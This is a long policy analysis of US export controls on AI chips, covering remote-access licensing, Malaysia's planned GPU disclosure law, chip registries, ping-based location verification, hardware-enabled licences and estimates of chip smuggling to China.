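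BIS will review these applications case by case. A data centre in Norway that wants to rent B200s to a Chinese company therefore gets a review on the merits, even though the same company would face a presumption of denial if it wanted to import the chips. The review may well end in a refusal too, but the rule sets no presumption that it will.

### Five more countries, and monthly reports

The rule separately requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. This requirement applies however a data centre uses the chips, and without the Diffusion Rule's exception for small orders, it can apply to very small shipments. In its reviews, BIS will consider how effective the country's export controls are and how well its government cooperates on enforcement. Holland & Knight adds that chips for the United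 Arab Emirates also need a licence, unless only preapproved companies are involved.

In the five countries, a supplier can send chips without a licence to a recipient with American headquarters or an American parent, as long as the supplier files monthly reports. A second National Law Review (2026) article lists what the reports contain: the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, any further users, the chip's classification and TPP, the product name, the quantity and the date. An official could use these reports to estimate how much computing power an American cloud company has bought in Malaysia. But the reports don't include serial numbers, so an inspector who found an H100 in a warehouse couldn't tell which shipment it came from.

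The exemption covers only this destination-based requirement. If the American company's Malaysian data centre rents more than 12,000,000 TPP to Chinese customers, § 744.24 still applies. That section doesn't cover data centres inside the United States, because nobody has exported their chips. Under this rule, a Chinese company could therefore rent 1,000 H100s in Virginia without a licence, but not in Kuala Lumpur.

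The rule also makes it harder for Chinese designers to have AI chips made abroad, as Huawei did when it bought TSMC wafers through Sophgo. A chip factory now needs a licence to ship certain advanced chips if their designer is neither "approved" nor "authorised". The requirement also affects some friendly countries. Israeli designers can't become authorised, so, according to Holland & Knight, those without approval face immediate disruption.

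### Nationality and danger

American export law mostly regulates AI chips by the buyer's location and nationality. A data centre in Norway needs a licence to rent 800 H100s to a Chinese agricultural company that wants to predict harvests, but a Norwegian company needs no licence to use 50,000 H100s in the same building to train a model that could help someone design a pathogen. BIS would not ask the Norwegian company to test the model, protect its weights or announce the training run.

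This may seem sensible to someone who considers the Chinese government the main danger, because nationality is then a rough but workable substitute for risk, and much easier to check than the purpose of a training run. The rules do consider some uses, such as military ones, but they were not written to catch a careless American developer or a European terrorist group, and they don't. Of the three motives discussed earlier, they serve the first, denying a rival an advantage, and help with the other two only incidentally.

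The Diffusion Rule's control on model weights came a little closer to regulating the models themselves, although it too applied only to exports. Since the rule's repeal, the chip rules have focused more strictly on hardware and customers.

Even so, the new rule creates some of the records that broader oversight would need. Sellers must ask foreign data centres who rents their chips, and the data centres must be able to answer. Licences can also carry conditions. The January policy already makes Chinese buyers screen their remote users, so BIS could presumably attach a security requirement to a licence for a foreign data centre, though it couldn't do this for a cluster in Texas. Under the export rules, the government will now get monthly figures on chips sent to an American company's data centre in Malaysia, but none for the company's much larger data centres in the United States.

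### Registering hardware at home

The revoked Executive Order 14110 would have closed part of that gap by requiring reports on the largest clusters. The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 apply to models and their developers. None of the three has required companies to get permission before buying or connecting chips.

Malaysia plans to go further than reporting on models, partly to support American export controls. On 12 November 2026, its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, announced a planned law requiring data centres to disclose their electricity use and the number of GPUs they import. He said the government needs to know who is behind each data centre and where it is. He also said that some parties had rented space in local data centres, imported GPUs and then re-exported them. According to The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026), Malaysia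 has approved 117 data-centre projects, 55 of which are operating.

Malaysia's planned duty on data centres to declare their GPUs will cover only those under US export controls, Johari told a Malaysian newspaper, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026). A data centre with only Huawei chips would have nothing to declare. The government expects to present its data-centre bill to parliament in 2027, so the duty will probably start after the American 90-day deadline. Malaysia has had export controls on the movement of advanced American AI chips since July 2025, according to The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb* (2026).

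It is also unclear how the authorities would check operators' reports. Johari didn't say whether operators would have to provide models and serial numbers, or whether anyone would inspect the buildings. Electricity use can conflict with a reported chip count, but it can't show how many chips are present. If a data centre reports 10,000 H100s, which draw 7 megawatts at full load, and its servers use 4, then 4,000 of the chips might be gone, or all 10,000 might be there and often idle. Tom's Hardware, as quoted by The Vanguard USA, considers it "virtually impossible" to work out the number of chips from power consumption alone.

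Finding out who uses the chips will be harder still. Malaysia's trade ministry says it has no details yet about the data centres' Chinese customers. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research in Malaysia, calls this understandable, because operators never had to disclose this information and most have confidentiality agreements with their clients. Some operators provide only the building, power and cooling, and may not know who ultimately uses the chips. Yet the American rule relies on chip sellers thousands of kilometres away to get this information from them.

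A US-style licence requirement and a register in the host country each make the other more effective. Malaysia could compare its import figures with the monthly reports that suppliers send to Washington. If the suppliers reported 5,000 H100s for a company's data centre and the company declared 3,000, both governments would have a reason to investigate. The two governments would have to share the data, but neither has announced any such sharing.

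### Does BIS have the authority?

American law clearly allows BIS to restrict chip shipments, but it is less clear whether BIS can restrict what a foreign company does with chips it already owns. For years, BIS advised that providing computing power was not subject to its regulations, because the provider doesn't send the user any product, software or technology. WilmerHale notes that BIS also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend its powers to cloud computing, apparently because it believed it needed the additional powers. The House of Representatives passed the bill, but it has not become law.

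The government replies that the new rule is about the hardware. This is fairly convincing for a new sale, because the seller is exporting a physical chip, and export rules have restricted what buyers may do with such chips since at least 2022, when they covered supercomputers. Making the sale depend on who will use the chip remotely is a modest extension of those rules.

The argument is weaker for a data centre that bought its chips years ago. BIS has to claim that taking on a new customer counts as a "transfer" of the chip, even though the chip stays in the same rack and belongs to the same company. A court could accept the rule for new sales and reject it for existing equipment. The threat of losing future shipments may still make most data centres comply, whatever a court would decide.

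The weakest part of BIS's position is its claim that the October 2023 rule always covered data centres that mainly served Chinese companies. It now advises anyone who broke that rule to come forward. But when it abandoned the Diffusion Rule in 2025, it said it would not enforce restrictions on AI models that would have limited cloud services to China, according to National Law Review. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about earlier arrangements contestable. Companies that relied on the older guidance have a legitimate complaint, even if the new restriction is a good idea.

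China objects to the whole approach. Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech* reports that a foreign ministry spokesperson called the rule "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction" and said China would take necessary measures.

### Can it cope with the work?

A licensing system also needs people to decide on applications, and the new rule will bring many more applications. Non-American buyers in five countries must now apply for purchases that in practice needed no licence before. Existing data centres must apply within the same 90 days, and each application may involve dozens of customers with complicated ownership.

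On the same assumptions as for the drug company's licence, a data centre that can't use 758 H100s while it waits for approval loses about $316,000 of their value each month. A firm outside the licensing system would avoid this loss, which is one reason a slow agency can push honest customers towards less careful suppliers.

There are already signs of strain. Malaysia's trade ministry had not issued an official notice about the rule by late November because it was waiting for clarification from Washington. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent publicly complained that the Commerce Department, which includes BIS, had been late to restrict chip exports to Megaspeed. President Trump suggested that the commerce secretary may have held back to avoid a quarrel with China. If so, the delay was a political choice that more staff would not have prevented.

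In the rule's defence, it is much narrower than the Diffusion Rule it replaced, which would have required licences worldwide. The new rule requires no licences for most countries unless a data centre serves a large amount of Chinese demand. It also exempts American companies, which include many of the biggest buyers in the five countries. BIS could reduce its workload further by restoring an exception for small orders there, since a hospital with eight H100s is unlikely to threaten national security.

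### Lost sales and Chinese substitutes

Nvidia lobbied against the rule and argued that limits on remote access would backfire on the United States, according to The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026). The rule could also reduce Nvidia's sales, because a data centre in Southeast Asia that loses its Chinese customers may order fewer chips. Nvidia had already told its cloud partners to limit Chinese customers to 49% of their new business, the Financial Times reported. For a data centre with 10,000 H100s, a 49% share would be 4,900 chips, more than six times the number that the new rule allows without a licence.

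How much Nvidia would lose depends on whether it can sell the chips to someone else. If it can't make enough to meet demand, a chip that doesn't go to Malaysia will go to another buyer, and the restriction costs Nvidia little. The January policy makes exporters certify that sales to China won't delay American orders, a condition that would be pointless if there were always plenty of chips. If supply catches up with demand, the restriction will reduce Nvidia's total sales.

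Host countries have more to lose. Malaysia's data-centre industry has attracted nearly $100 billion in investment since 2021, and CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) reports that analysts warn tighter scrutiny could slow its growth. Tan expects more scrutiny and perhaps delays to some projects, but no fundamental change in demand. He thinks the risk is concentrated in data centres that use many advanced American chips to serve Chinese customers.

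The restriction could also backfire if it drives customers to Chinese chips. Chinese companies that can't rent Nvidia chips abroad have more reason to buy from Huawei, and foreign data centres could serve them with Huawei chips without needing an American licence for Nvidia hardware. The extra revenue would help Huawei improve its products. Huang has long argued that the United States benefits when Nvidia sells more to China.

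In the short run, Huawei could not replace much of this capacity. Its estimated output in 2026 is less than 4% of Nvidia's in computing power, it lacks the memory to make many more chips, and any it sent to Malaysia would reduce the supply in China. Chinese AI companies also seem to consider Chinese chips a worse alternative, since Reuters reported that they were trying to secure capacity at overseas data centres in the days before the rule appeared.

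The objection is more serious in the longer run, especially for those who want worldwide oversight and not just an American lead. A Malaysian data centre that replaced 5,000 Nvidia chips with Huawei chips would no longer appear in suppliers' monthly reports to Washington, and under Malaysia's current plan it would not have to declare the new chips to the Malaysian authorities either.

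## How can a chip be followed after it is sold?

Officials can't use the monthly reports that suppliers now send to Washington to follow a particular chip, because the reports don't include serial numbers. To do that, they would need a chip registry and ways to check that its entries are still true.

### One chip from factory to scrapping

BIS has no such registry, so the journey below is invented, but most of it relies on paperwork and chip features that already exist.

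Suppose TSMC finishes a B200 for Nvidia. The chip gets a serial number on the outside and a secret cryptographic key inside. The registry stores the serial number and a matching public key. Anyone can use the public key to check that a message came from the holder of the secret key, but nobody can use it to work out the secret key. A thief could peel the serial number off one chip and stick it on another, but would have to break into the hardware to copy the secret key.

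Suppose Nvidia sells a chip to a server maker, and the finished server passes through a distributor and a reseller to a data centre in Malaysia. The seller and the buyer could both be required to report each transfer, and officials would investigate if only one of them did. CNAS (2025) proposed a similar duty to notify BIS of every export, re-export and change of ownership, which BIS could introduce under its existing powers. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) lists documents that could back up such reports, including air waybills, customs filings and warehouse receipts. It notes that there are only a few major distributors but many small resellers, so officials are probably most likely to lose track of a chip near the end of the supply chain.

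Documents can also be false. On 1 October 2026, the United States arrested a man accused of sending servers worth more than $300 million to China with paperwork for Malaysia and Singapore, according to El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026).

While the server is in a crate, nobody can contact the chip electronically. To get around this, US authorities have sometimes hidden separate tracking devices in shipments they considered high-risk, according to a Reuters report quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025).

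When the data centre installs the server, it reports which building and rack the server is in. The chip, now switched on, signs a message with its secret key, which confirms that the right chip has arrived. The entry changes again whenever the owner moves the chip, sells it or sends it for repair.

Repairs need particular care because an owner could easily claim that a missing chip had broken down. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre, where staff replaced about 0.45% a year. At that rate, a data centre with 10,000 chips would replace about 45 a year. If it reported 400 failures in a year, officials should ask to see the broken chips. The registry could keep each faulty chip on the owner's account until the manufacturer confirmed its return.

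When the owner eventually scraps the chip, the recycler reports its destruction, and an inspector sometimes watches. Without this step, an owner could report a working chip as scrap and sell it. Baker and colleagues suggest checking random samples of chips from manufacture to destruction. They expect chips already in use to be a challenge, though inspectors could perhaps later find out who owns many of them and where they are. Ansari thinks a registry needs engineering work but no fundamental research.

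### How many chips does an inspector have to check?

Inspectors don't have to look at every chip. Suppose 1% of a large fleet is missing, and they pick 300 chips at random from the registry and ask to see them. The chance that all 300 are present is

0.99^300 ≈ 4.9%

so they will find at least one gap about 95% of the time. The size of the fleet hardly matters. A sample of 300 works about as well for a million chips as for 100,000.

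Inspectors need more checks when a smaller share of the chips is missing. If 0.1% are missing, a sample of 300 has only a 26% chance of finding a gap, and inspectors would need about 3,000 checks to raise that to 95%. They would need only 14 checks for a 96% chance of finding a gap at the firm in the first section, which secretly sold 200 of its 1,000 chips.

A clean sample of 300 chips is good evidence that no more than about 1% of the fleet is missing. In a fleet of a million, however, 1% is 10,000 chips, as many as in the hidden cluster discussed earlier. Sampling also cannot find chips that were never registered.

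The calculation also assumes that inspectors pick chips at random from the whole fleet, rather than picking a few buildings and checking chips there. Suppose the fleet is spread evenly over 100 data centres, and one of them has sold all its chips. Inspectors who visited three data centres and checked 100 chips in each would have only a 3% chance of visiting that one. A random sample of 300 chips would give them a 95% chance of detecting the sale, but they would have to visit about 95 of the 100 sites.

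Avellar and Grunewald suggest that BIS could avoid the travel by asking owners to send in particular chips. The owner would have 24–48 hours to ship the chip to a nearby US embassy or similar office, and BIS might provide a replacement in the meantime. Video inspections are another cheap option. An auditor might tell staff to open a certain rack or hold up a code, which makes it harder to substitute a recording or an AI-generated video.

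In-person inspections can also fail. In 2026, US prosecutors indicted three men with links to the server maker Super Micro for allegedly conspiring to smuggle chips to China. Avellar and Grunewald report that the scheme used dummy servers, with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers, to stand in for machines that had already left for China. One of the accused posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection.

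If 1% of the chips were missing and inspectors recognised only half of such dummies, they could detect only 0.5%, and their chance of finding a gap with 300 checks would fall from 95% to 78%. The best remedy is to switch on the chip and make it sign a message, which a sticker can't do.

### How ping-based location verification works

A chip that can sign messages can also help to show where it is, without an inspector in the building. The method has three steps:

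1. A trusted "landmark" server at a known location sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back.
3. The server checks the signature and measures how long the reply took.

The random number is different each time, so nobody can prepare the reply in advance. The timing works because signals in optical fibre cover only about 200 km per millisecond. If the round trip took 10 milliseconds, the signal travelled for at most 5 milliseconds each way:

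5 ms × 200 km/ms = 1,000 km

The chip is therefore within 1,000 km of the server. If the server is in Singapore, this rules out mainland China, which is more than 2,000 km away. The measurement doesn't show whether the chip is in Singapore or Kuala Lumpur. A server in Hanoi, less than 200 km from the Chinese border, would need a reply in well under 2 milliseconds to rule out China. For this reason, Avellar and Grunewald recommend a dense network of landmarks near high-risk countries.

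A slow reply is weak evidence that a chip is far away, because cables take detours and network equipment adds delays. A chip in Kuala Lumpur may seem much further from Singapore than it is. *AI compute governance verifying AI chip location*, a forum post that tries out the method, identifies frequent false positives as a problem. A regulator should probably repeat the test many times and use the fastest reply, since delays can only make a chip look too far away.

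Cheating is possible but not easy. Signals travel through air at about 300 km per millisecond, so a smuggler with a dedicated radio link could answer within 10 milliseconds from up to 1,500 km away. The link would be expensive and still wouldn't reach from Singapore to China. An attacker could also take over a landmark server and falsify its measurements.

A more worrying possibility is that someone with physical access to the chip extracts its secret key. A cheap computer in Malaysia could then answer every ping while the chip ran in China. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose identifying each chip by its hardware characteristics instead of a key. Their prototype recognised chips with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small tests.

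A fast, correctly signed reply shows that something with the chip's key was near the landmark at that moment. Like other kinds of tracking, it doesn't show who was using the chip or what for. If there is no reply, the chip may be in China, but it may also be broken, switched off or still in its box. A registry helps to tell these cases apart. If a data centre normally replaces 45 chips a year and 500 stop replying in one week, officials know to send an inspector there.

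GPS would be more precise, but its signals are easy to fake and too weak to get through data centre walls, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

Pings are also cheap. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the chip software would cost under $1 million and the landmark servers $2.5–12.5 million a year. Spread over the four million H100s and H200s that Nvidia says it sold outside China, even the highest server estimate comes to about $3 per chip per year. Avellar and Grunewald think a system could be ready in about a year, whereas Scher and Thiergart estimated two to four years.

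### Which methods can regulators rely on?

Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) compared the options in *Tracking AI Chips*, published in October 2026. One of them, Jacob Feldgoise, explains their results in an interview with Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*. They looked at five categories:

- physical inspections
- mail-in inspections, where the owner sends the chip to an inspector
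- video inspections
- inventory management tools
- geolocation, which includes GPS, pings and estimates based on the networks a chip connects to

A method had to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and pings met all four criteria. The others were not secure enough, and some were also not accurate or verifiable enough.

The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare how many diverted chips pings and physical inspections would detect for the money spent. Inspections did not detect more chips per dollar than pings in any of them. This is plausible, because once the software and landmarks exist, pinging another 100,000 chips costs almost nothing, while inspectors have to travel to every site. The result holds across many assumptions about costs and smuggling, but it could still be wrong if the model itself is mistaken.

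Feldgoise says pings have serious limitations. These location checks still give investigators leads and force smugglers to spend money on evading them. He expects this to deter some smuggling but says the amount is unknowable. He thinks no enforcement system will stop all smuggling, and that the realistic goal is to disrupt the large smuggling rings. He says physical inspections would usefully supplement pings, especially for following up on suspicious results.

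Avellar and Grunewald rate mail-in checks as highly effective, on a par with pings and visits, while the CSET researchers exclude them. The CSET researchers seem to have the better case if the embassy only reads serial numbers, because an owner could send a different chip with the right label. A flight from Shenzhen to Singapore takes only about four hours, so a smuggler who could get the chip back from the buyer might return it in time. Mail-in checks would be more convincing if embassy staff tested the chip's secret key, but a smuggler might still return the real chip for the test.

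Cheap detection also makes investigation the bottleneck. If pings flagged 5,000 chips, investigators would still have to find out which were stolen and which were merely offline. The Trump administration has requested $450 million for BIS for 2027, but Avellar and Grunewald don't think even that would give the agency all the resources it needs. They suggest accrediting private auditors to do part of the work.

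### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software, introduced in December 2025 as a tool for managing data centres, can already do some of this. The customer installs a small open-source program on its servers, and the program reads data about each GPU and sends it to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. On Blackwell and Rubin chips, the software can also confirm cryptographically that the hardware is genuine, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026).

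The software was voluntary at first. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, pointed out that this made it a poor tool against smuggling, since an operator with something to hide could decline to use it. Nvidia then began requiring it of cloud companies in Southeast Asia that wanted to become official partners, which get preferred access to its chips. Tom's Hardware reported this in *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, citing a Bloomberg report.

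On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that Fleet Intelligence would become mandatory for all "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI computing power) outside the United States. According to Hardwareluxx's *KI-Chip-Exporte*, these companies will have to use the software to prove the identity and location of their chips in BIS audits, and Nvidia will continue to check some sites in person. Nvidia did not say when the requirement would take effect.

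Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 GPUs. Trading Center's *Azioni Nvidia, controlli obbligatori per i neocloud esteri* notes that Nvidia has not said how many it ought to cover, so nobody can calculate the share. 100,000 is 2.5% of the four million H100s and H200s sold outside China. This is only a rough indication of scale, because many of those chips don't belong to neoclouds and the software also covers newer models.

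Nvidia has not explained how auditors will verify locations either. PC Gamer's *Nvidia has built location tracking tech* cites a December 2025 Reuters report that the company had built a feature to estimate a chip's location from communication delays with Nvidia's servers. The audits could be as reliable as other ping-based checks if they use signed and timed replies. If they mostly rely on an inventory that the customer's own software reports, they would be more like the management tools that the CSET researchers found insecure.

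Nvidia also has a conflict of interest because it monitors its own customers. Jensen Huang said Nvidia had "counted every one" of its GPUs at Megaspeed, the cloud company that denies diverting chips to China. He may be right, but outsiders can't confirm the count without access to the evidence. BIS should therefore be able to query chips itself or through an independent auditor, instead of relying only on Nvidia's reports.

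### Is the Chip Security Act law yet?

The Chip Security Act would make location checks a legal requirement for exported chips. As of early December 2026, it was close to becoming law.

News reports about the Chip Security Act are easy to confuse with reports about other chip bills that Congress was considering at the same time. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Act 42–0 in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026) describes the committee's 42–2 vote in January on a different bill, about export licences. The Senate has passed another bill, the Stop Stealing our Chips Act, according to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. That bill targets smuggling and would give whistleblowers 10–30% of the fines that result from their information.

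On 3 December, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee agreed to include the Chip Security Act in the annual defence bill. According to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, this was the last approval needed to include it. Congress still has to pass the defence bill, as it has done every year for half a century, and the president has to sign it.

The committee's version gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for AI chips that companies export, re-export or transfer abroad. If the act became law in December 2026, the requirement could come as late as December 2027. It would not cover chips in the United States or, apparently, chips that are already abroad and stay with their owners.

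Under the act, the Commerce Department could accept inspections or statements from companies instead of pings, and Eastland reports that the version in the defence bill mentions "inventory monitoring". That flexibility could make the law much weaker than its supporters hope, because the CSET researchers don't consider inventory tools secure enough. They recommend accepting any method, but only if it meets all four of their criteria. ZDNet Korea reports that the department can also waive parts of the rules if they would harm American competitiveness.

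Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the committee's text calls on-site audits "periodic" rather than random. A data centre that knew the date could borrow chips for the day or bring in dummies. Rehman acknowledges that the word doesn't rule out surprise visits, so the department could fix this when it writes the detailed rules. Rehman, who isn't a lawyer, also considers a year too long to wait.

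In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman, says Nvidia representatives told him privately that they could meet the requirement. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) notes that they never put this in writing and that Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment. Foster's account is second-hand, and he co-sponsored the bill. Even so, Nvidia's decision to make its own tracking software mandatory makes it hard to argue that tracking is infeasible, though it doesn't show that the software can withstand a determined smuggler.

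### Chips that need a licence to keep working

Pings and inspections can reveal that a chip is missing, but the chip still works for whoever has it. A hardware-enabled mechanism is a feature built into the chip that helps enforce a rule, and some proposed versions would make a stolen chip useless.

The main example is the time-limited operating licence that Al Ramiah and colleagues would build into chips. The chip contains a counter and the licensing authority's public key. Every month, say, the authority sends a licence, which is a signed message allowing a certain number of operations. The chip checks the signature and adds the allowance to its counter. The counter runs down as the chip works, and when it reaches zero, the chip stops or slows down. Each licence must include a new random number that the chip generated, so the owner can't use the same licence twice.

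Ansari describes a design with 10,000 small security blocks spread across the chip. Each block controls an essential piece of circuitry, so a thief who disabled one would still face the others. At about 40,000 transistors per block, they would take up

10,000 × 40,000 = 400 million transistors

or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100. In a gentler scheme from RAND, a chip without a valid licence would fall to 1% of its normal performance.

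If someone stole 1,000 H100s, each with a fresh 30-day licence for full 16-bit speed, the chips could perform at most 2.6 × 10^24 operations before the licences ran out, about a quarter of the EU's training threshold. Under the RAND scheme, the 1,000 chips would then be worth about as much as ten normal H100s. With daily licences, the thief would get only a thirtieth as much computing before the slowdown, but an honest data centre would also halt after one day if the licensing system failed.

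None of this is ready, although the H100 already has a built-in key, checks its own firmware (the basic software that runs the chip) when it starts, and can count its operations. The counters were made for debugging, and the chip's owner can access them through the firmware. Ansari therefore classes on-chip licences and off-switches as needing further research. Such features might not be widespread until 2032–2034, and older chips would still lack them because an update cannot add circuits. Scher and Thiergart doubt that the H100 is secure enough against someone who reinstalls old firmware, so even software-only controls might need new chips.

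A more ambitious design, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG), adds a second processor that monitors everything the AI chip does. Both sit in a tamper-proof case, and if someone opened the case, the second processor would erase its secrets or permanently disable the chip. It could also count operations or prove that a developer had followed a rule. Scher and Thiergart argue that a strong version would make location checks unnecessary, because regulators could enforce their rules wherever the chip was.

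Another idea is to limit how fast a chip can exchange data with chips outside an approved group. One proposal would set the limit at 1 gigabyte per second, compared with 900 gigabytes per second for Nvidia's link between H100s. Stolen chips could still run small models but would struggle to train a large one together. Ansari warns that this may not work for long, because startups have already trained models with up to 10 billion weights on computers on different continents, using ordinary internet connections.

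### Backdoors, privacy and kill switches

Nvidia's best-known objection is the title of a 2025 blog post by its chief security officer, David Reber: "No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware." Reber argues that no secret backdoor is good, because any hidden way into a chip is a vulnerability that a criminal or a hostile government might also find.

This is a strong argument against a secret off-switch, and it also applies to some extent to an openly announced one. If thousands of data centres needed monthly licences from one authority, an attack on that authority could shut them all down, and anyone who stole its signing key could issue licences to smugglers.

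The argument is much weaker against pings. A chip answers a ping only by signing a random number, and the code can be public, as it is for Fleet Intelligence. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* reports that security specialists think location checks can work without making chips less secure. Some risk remains, because any program that answers messages from outside can have bugs. Data centres that keep their chips off the internet for security reasons would need physical inspections instead.

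CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the Chip Security Act, claims in *The Chip Security Act* that the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches. The clause it quotes is narrower. In the 2025 text, nothing in the act may be read to require mechanisms that hinder a chip's functioning, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism" (geofencing would disable a chip outside a permitted area). So the act wouldn't force Nvidia to build a kill switch, but the clause doesn't seem to stop Nvidia from adding one voluntarily or another law from requiring one.

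The privacy objection also depends on the method. A ping reveals little more than a rough distance. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a device that would reveal even less, because it measures its own distance from a landmark and reports only that it is in a permitted area. Fleet Intelligence collects much more, including how heavily customers use their GPUs and how much power the GPUs draw. A competitor could use such data to guess when a company was training a large model, so customers have good reason to ask who can see it. A regulator who only wants to know where the chips are doesn't need most of it.

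A chip's location is worth tracking because a chip that was supposed to be in Singapore and is now in Shenzhen has clearly gone astray. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that a location means little without context, and it is true that a GPU in Singapore could be serving an American company or an intermediary with ties to China.

Foreign governments may be the hardest to reassure. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in 2025 over suspected backdoors in the H20, a chip that Nvidia was allowed to sell there. The suspicion may have been partly tactical, but foreign buyers do have reason to worry. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an influential paper in favour of pings, mentions that regulators might in future remotely lock or slow down chips in restricted places. A country that depended on American chips would then need American permission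 to use them, and a clause in US law would offer little protection because Congress could later repeal it.

Ansari considers sovereignty, rather than technology, the main objection to remote shutdown. One answer could be to require several governments to agree before anyone can disable a chip, but Ansari notes that such arrangements exist only as concepts.

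## How much hardware is already unaccounted for, and could it be found?

Registries and location checks work best on chips sold after the rules take effect. But millions of AI chips are already in use, and smugglers have probably taken several hundred thousand of them to China.

### How many chips have smugglers taken to China?

Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers moved more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. The figure is consistent with Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which gives a median estimate of 466,000 chips and a 90% confidence range from 211,000 to almost 1.1 million. Many of these chips were faster than an H100, so the median estimate of their total computing power is about 660,000 H100-equivalents (range 290,000 to 1.6 million). That would be roughly a third of China's AI computing power but only 3% of the world's. The estimate doesn't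 include chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

Epoch AI estimated the total in two ways. The first starts with chips that left the legal supply chain. Indictments and news investigations describe diverted or missing chips worth about 280,000 H100-equivalents. Some of these allegations may be wrong and some of the chips may never have reached China, so Epoch AI reduces the figure. It then scales the result up for smuggling that nobody noticed. Its guess is that 10–80% of diversion comes to light, with a median of 25%. (A footnote gives the upper end as 60%.)

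A rough version of the calculation shows how much depends on that guess. Two cases make up nine-tenths of the 280,000. With middle values for how much of each reached China, about 190,000 H100-equivalents remain, and a further discount of a fifth for inaccurate reports leaves about 150,000. The total is then

150,000 ÷ 0.25 = 600,000 at the median detection rate

150,000 ÷ 0.80 ≈ 190,000 if most smuggling comes to light

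150,000 ÷ 0.10 = 1,500,000 if very little does

Epoch AI's full simulation gives similar results for this method, with a median of 530,000 and a range from 180,000 to 1.6 million. So most of the uncertainty comes from one number, which Epoch AI based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

The second method estimates sales inside China, where selling the chips is legal and vendors have to advertise to find customers. Epoch AI multiplies the likely number of vendors (38–150 in 2024) by the number of chips each sells in a year (about 200 to 12,000), then adds some for buyers who arrange their own imports. This gives a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents. The rough agreement between the two methods is reassuring, but they aren't fully independent, because both use some of the same news reports and probably count some of the same chips.

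The vendor method comes from CNAS, where Grunewald and Fist had estimated that 140,000 chips reached China in 2024. CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025) gives their range as 10,000 to several hundred thousand. As one piece of evidence, they searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. Sellers who mentioned their stock claimed an average of about 1,200 GPUs for server listings and 400 for card listings, which would imply roughly 100,000 H100s on offer in December 2024. CNAS calls these data patchy and likely unreliable. Sellers can advertise chips they don't have or chips that another seller is also advertising.

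The available figures for 2026 are only assumptions. The Institute for Progress assumes that smugglers will take 276,000 chips, or 4% of what American companies planned to produce, according to Expansión's *Contrabando de chips genera daños de hasta 2,500 mdd* (2026). The true number could be lower, since prosecutors have disrupted several large smuggling operations.

### The cases behind the estimates

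The largest American prosecution is the Super Micro case, which involved the dummy servers. The March 2026 indictment accuses three men, including company co-founder Wally Liaw, of conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion worth of AI technology to China. One of them, contractor Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty to four counts in October, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. Liaw denies the charges, according to Constantin (2026), *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*. Super Micro is not a defendant. Epoch AI estimates that the servers held about 80,000 chips. But prosecutors specifically allege only that servers worth $510 million reached China, so Epoch AI's model allows for anything from half to all of the $2.5 billion.

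In a smaller case, the Texas company Hao Global and its founder pleaded guilty in October 2025 to exporting, or trying to export, at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s, according to The Cipher Brief's *How China Built AI Dominance on Stolen American Silicon*. Epoch AI counts only 1,776 chips from this case as having reached China. Those chips would cost $39–53 million at 2025 prices, so a good part of the scheme probably failed.

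Other countries have also caught shipments. In October 2026, Malaysian customs officers found 30 servers worth over $12 million at Kuala Lumpur's airport, and they suspect the same group of trying to ship 72 servers in June. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia seizes $12 million worth of advanced AI chips* reports that customs has linked the network to at least five cases worth over $25 million in total, about 1% of the value in the Super Micro indictment. Officials haven't said where the servers were going. China is one possible destination, but AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) cites a Bloomberg report that more than 8,000 AI chips went to Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company.

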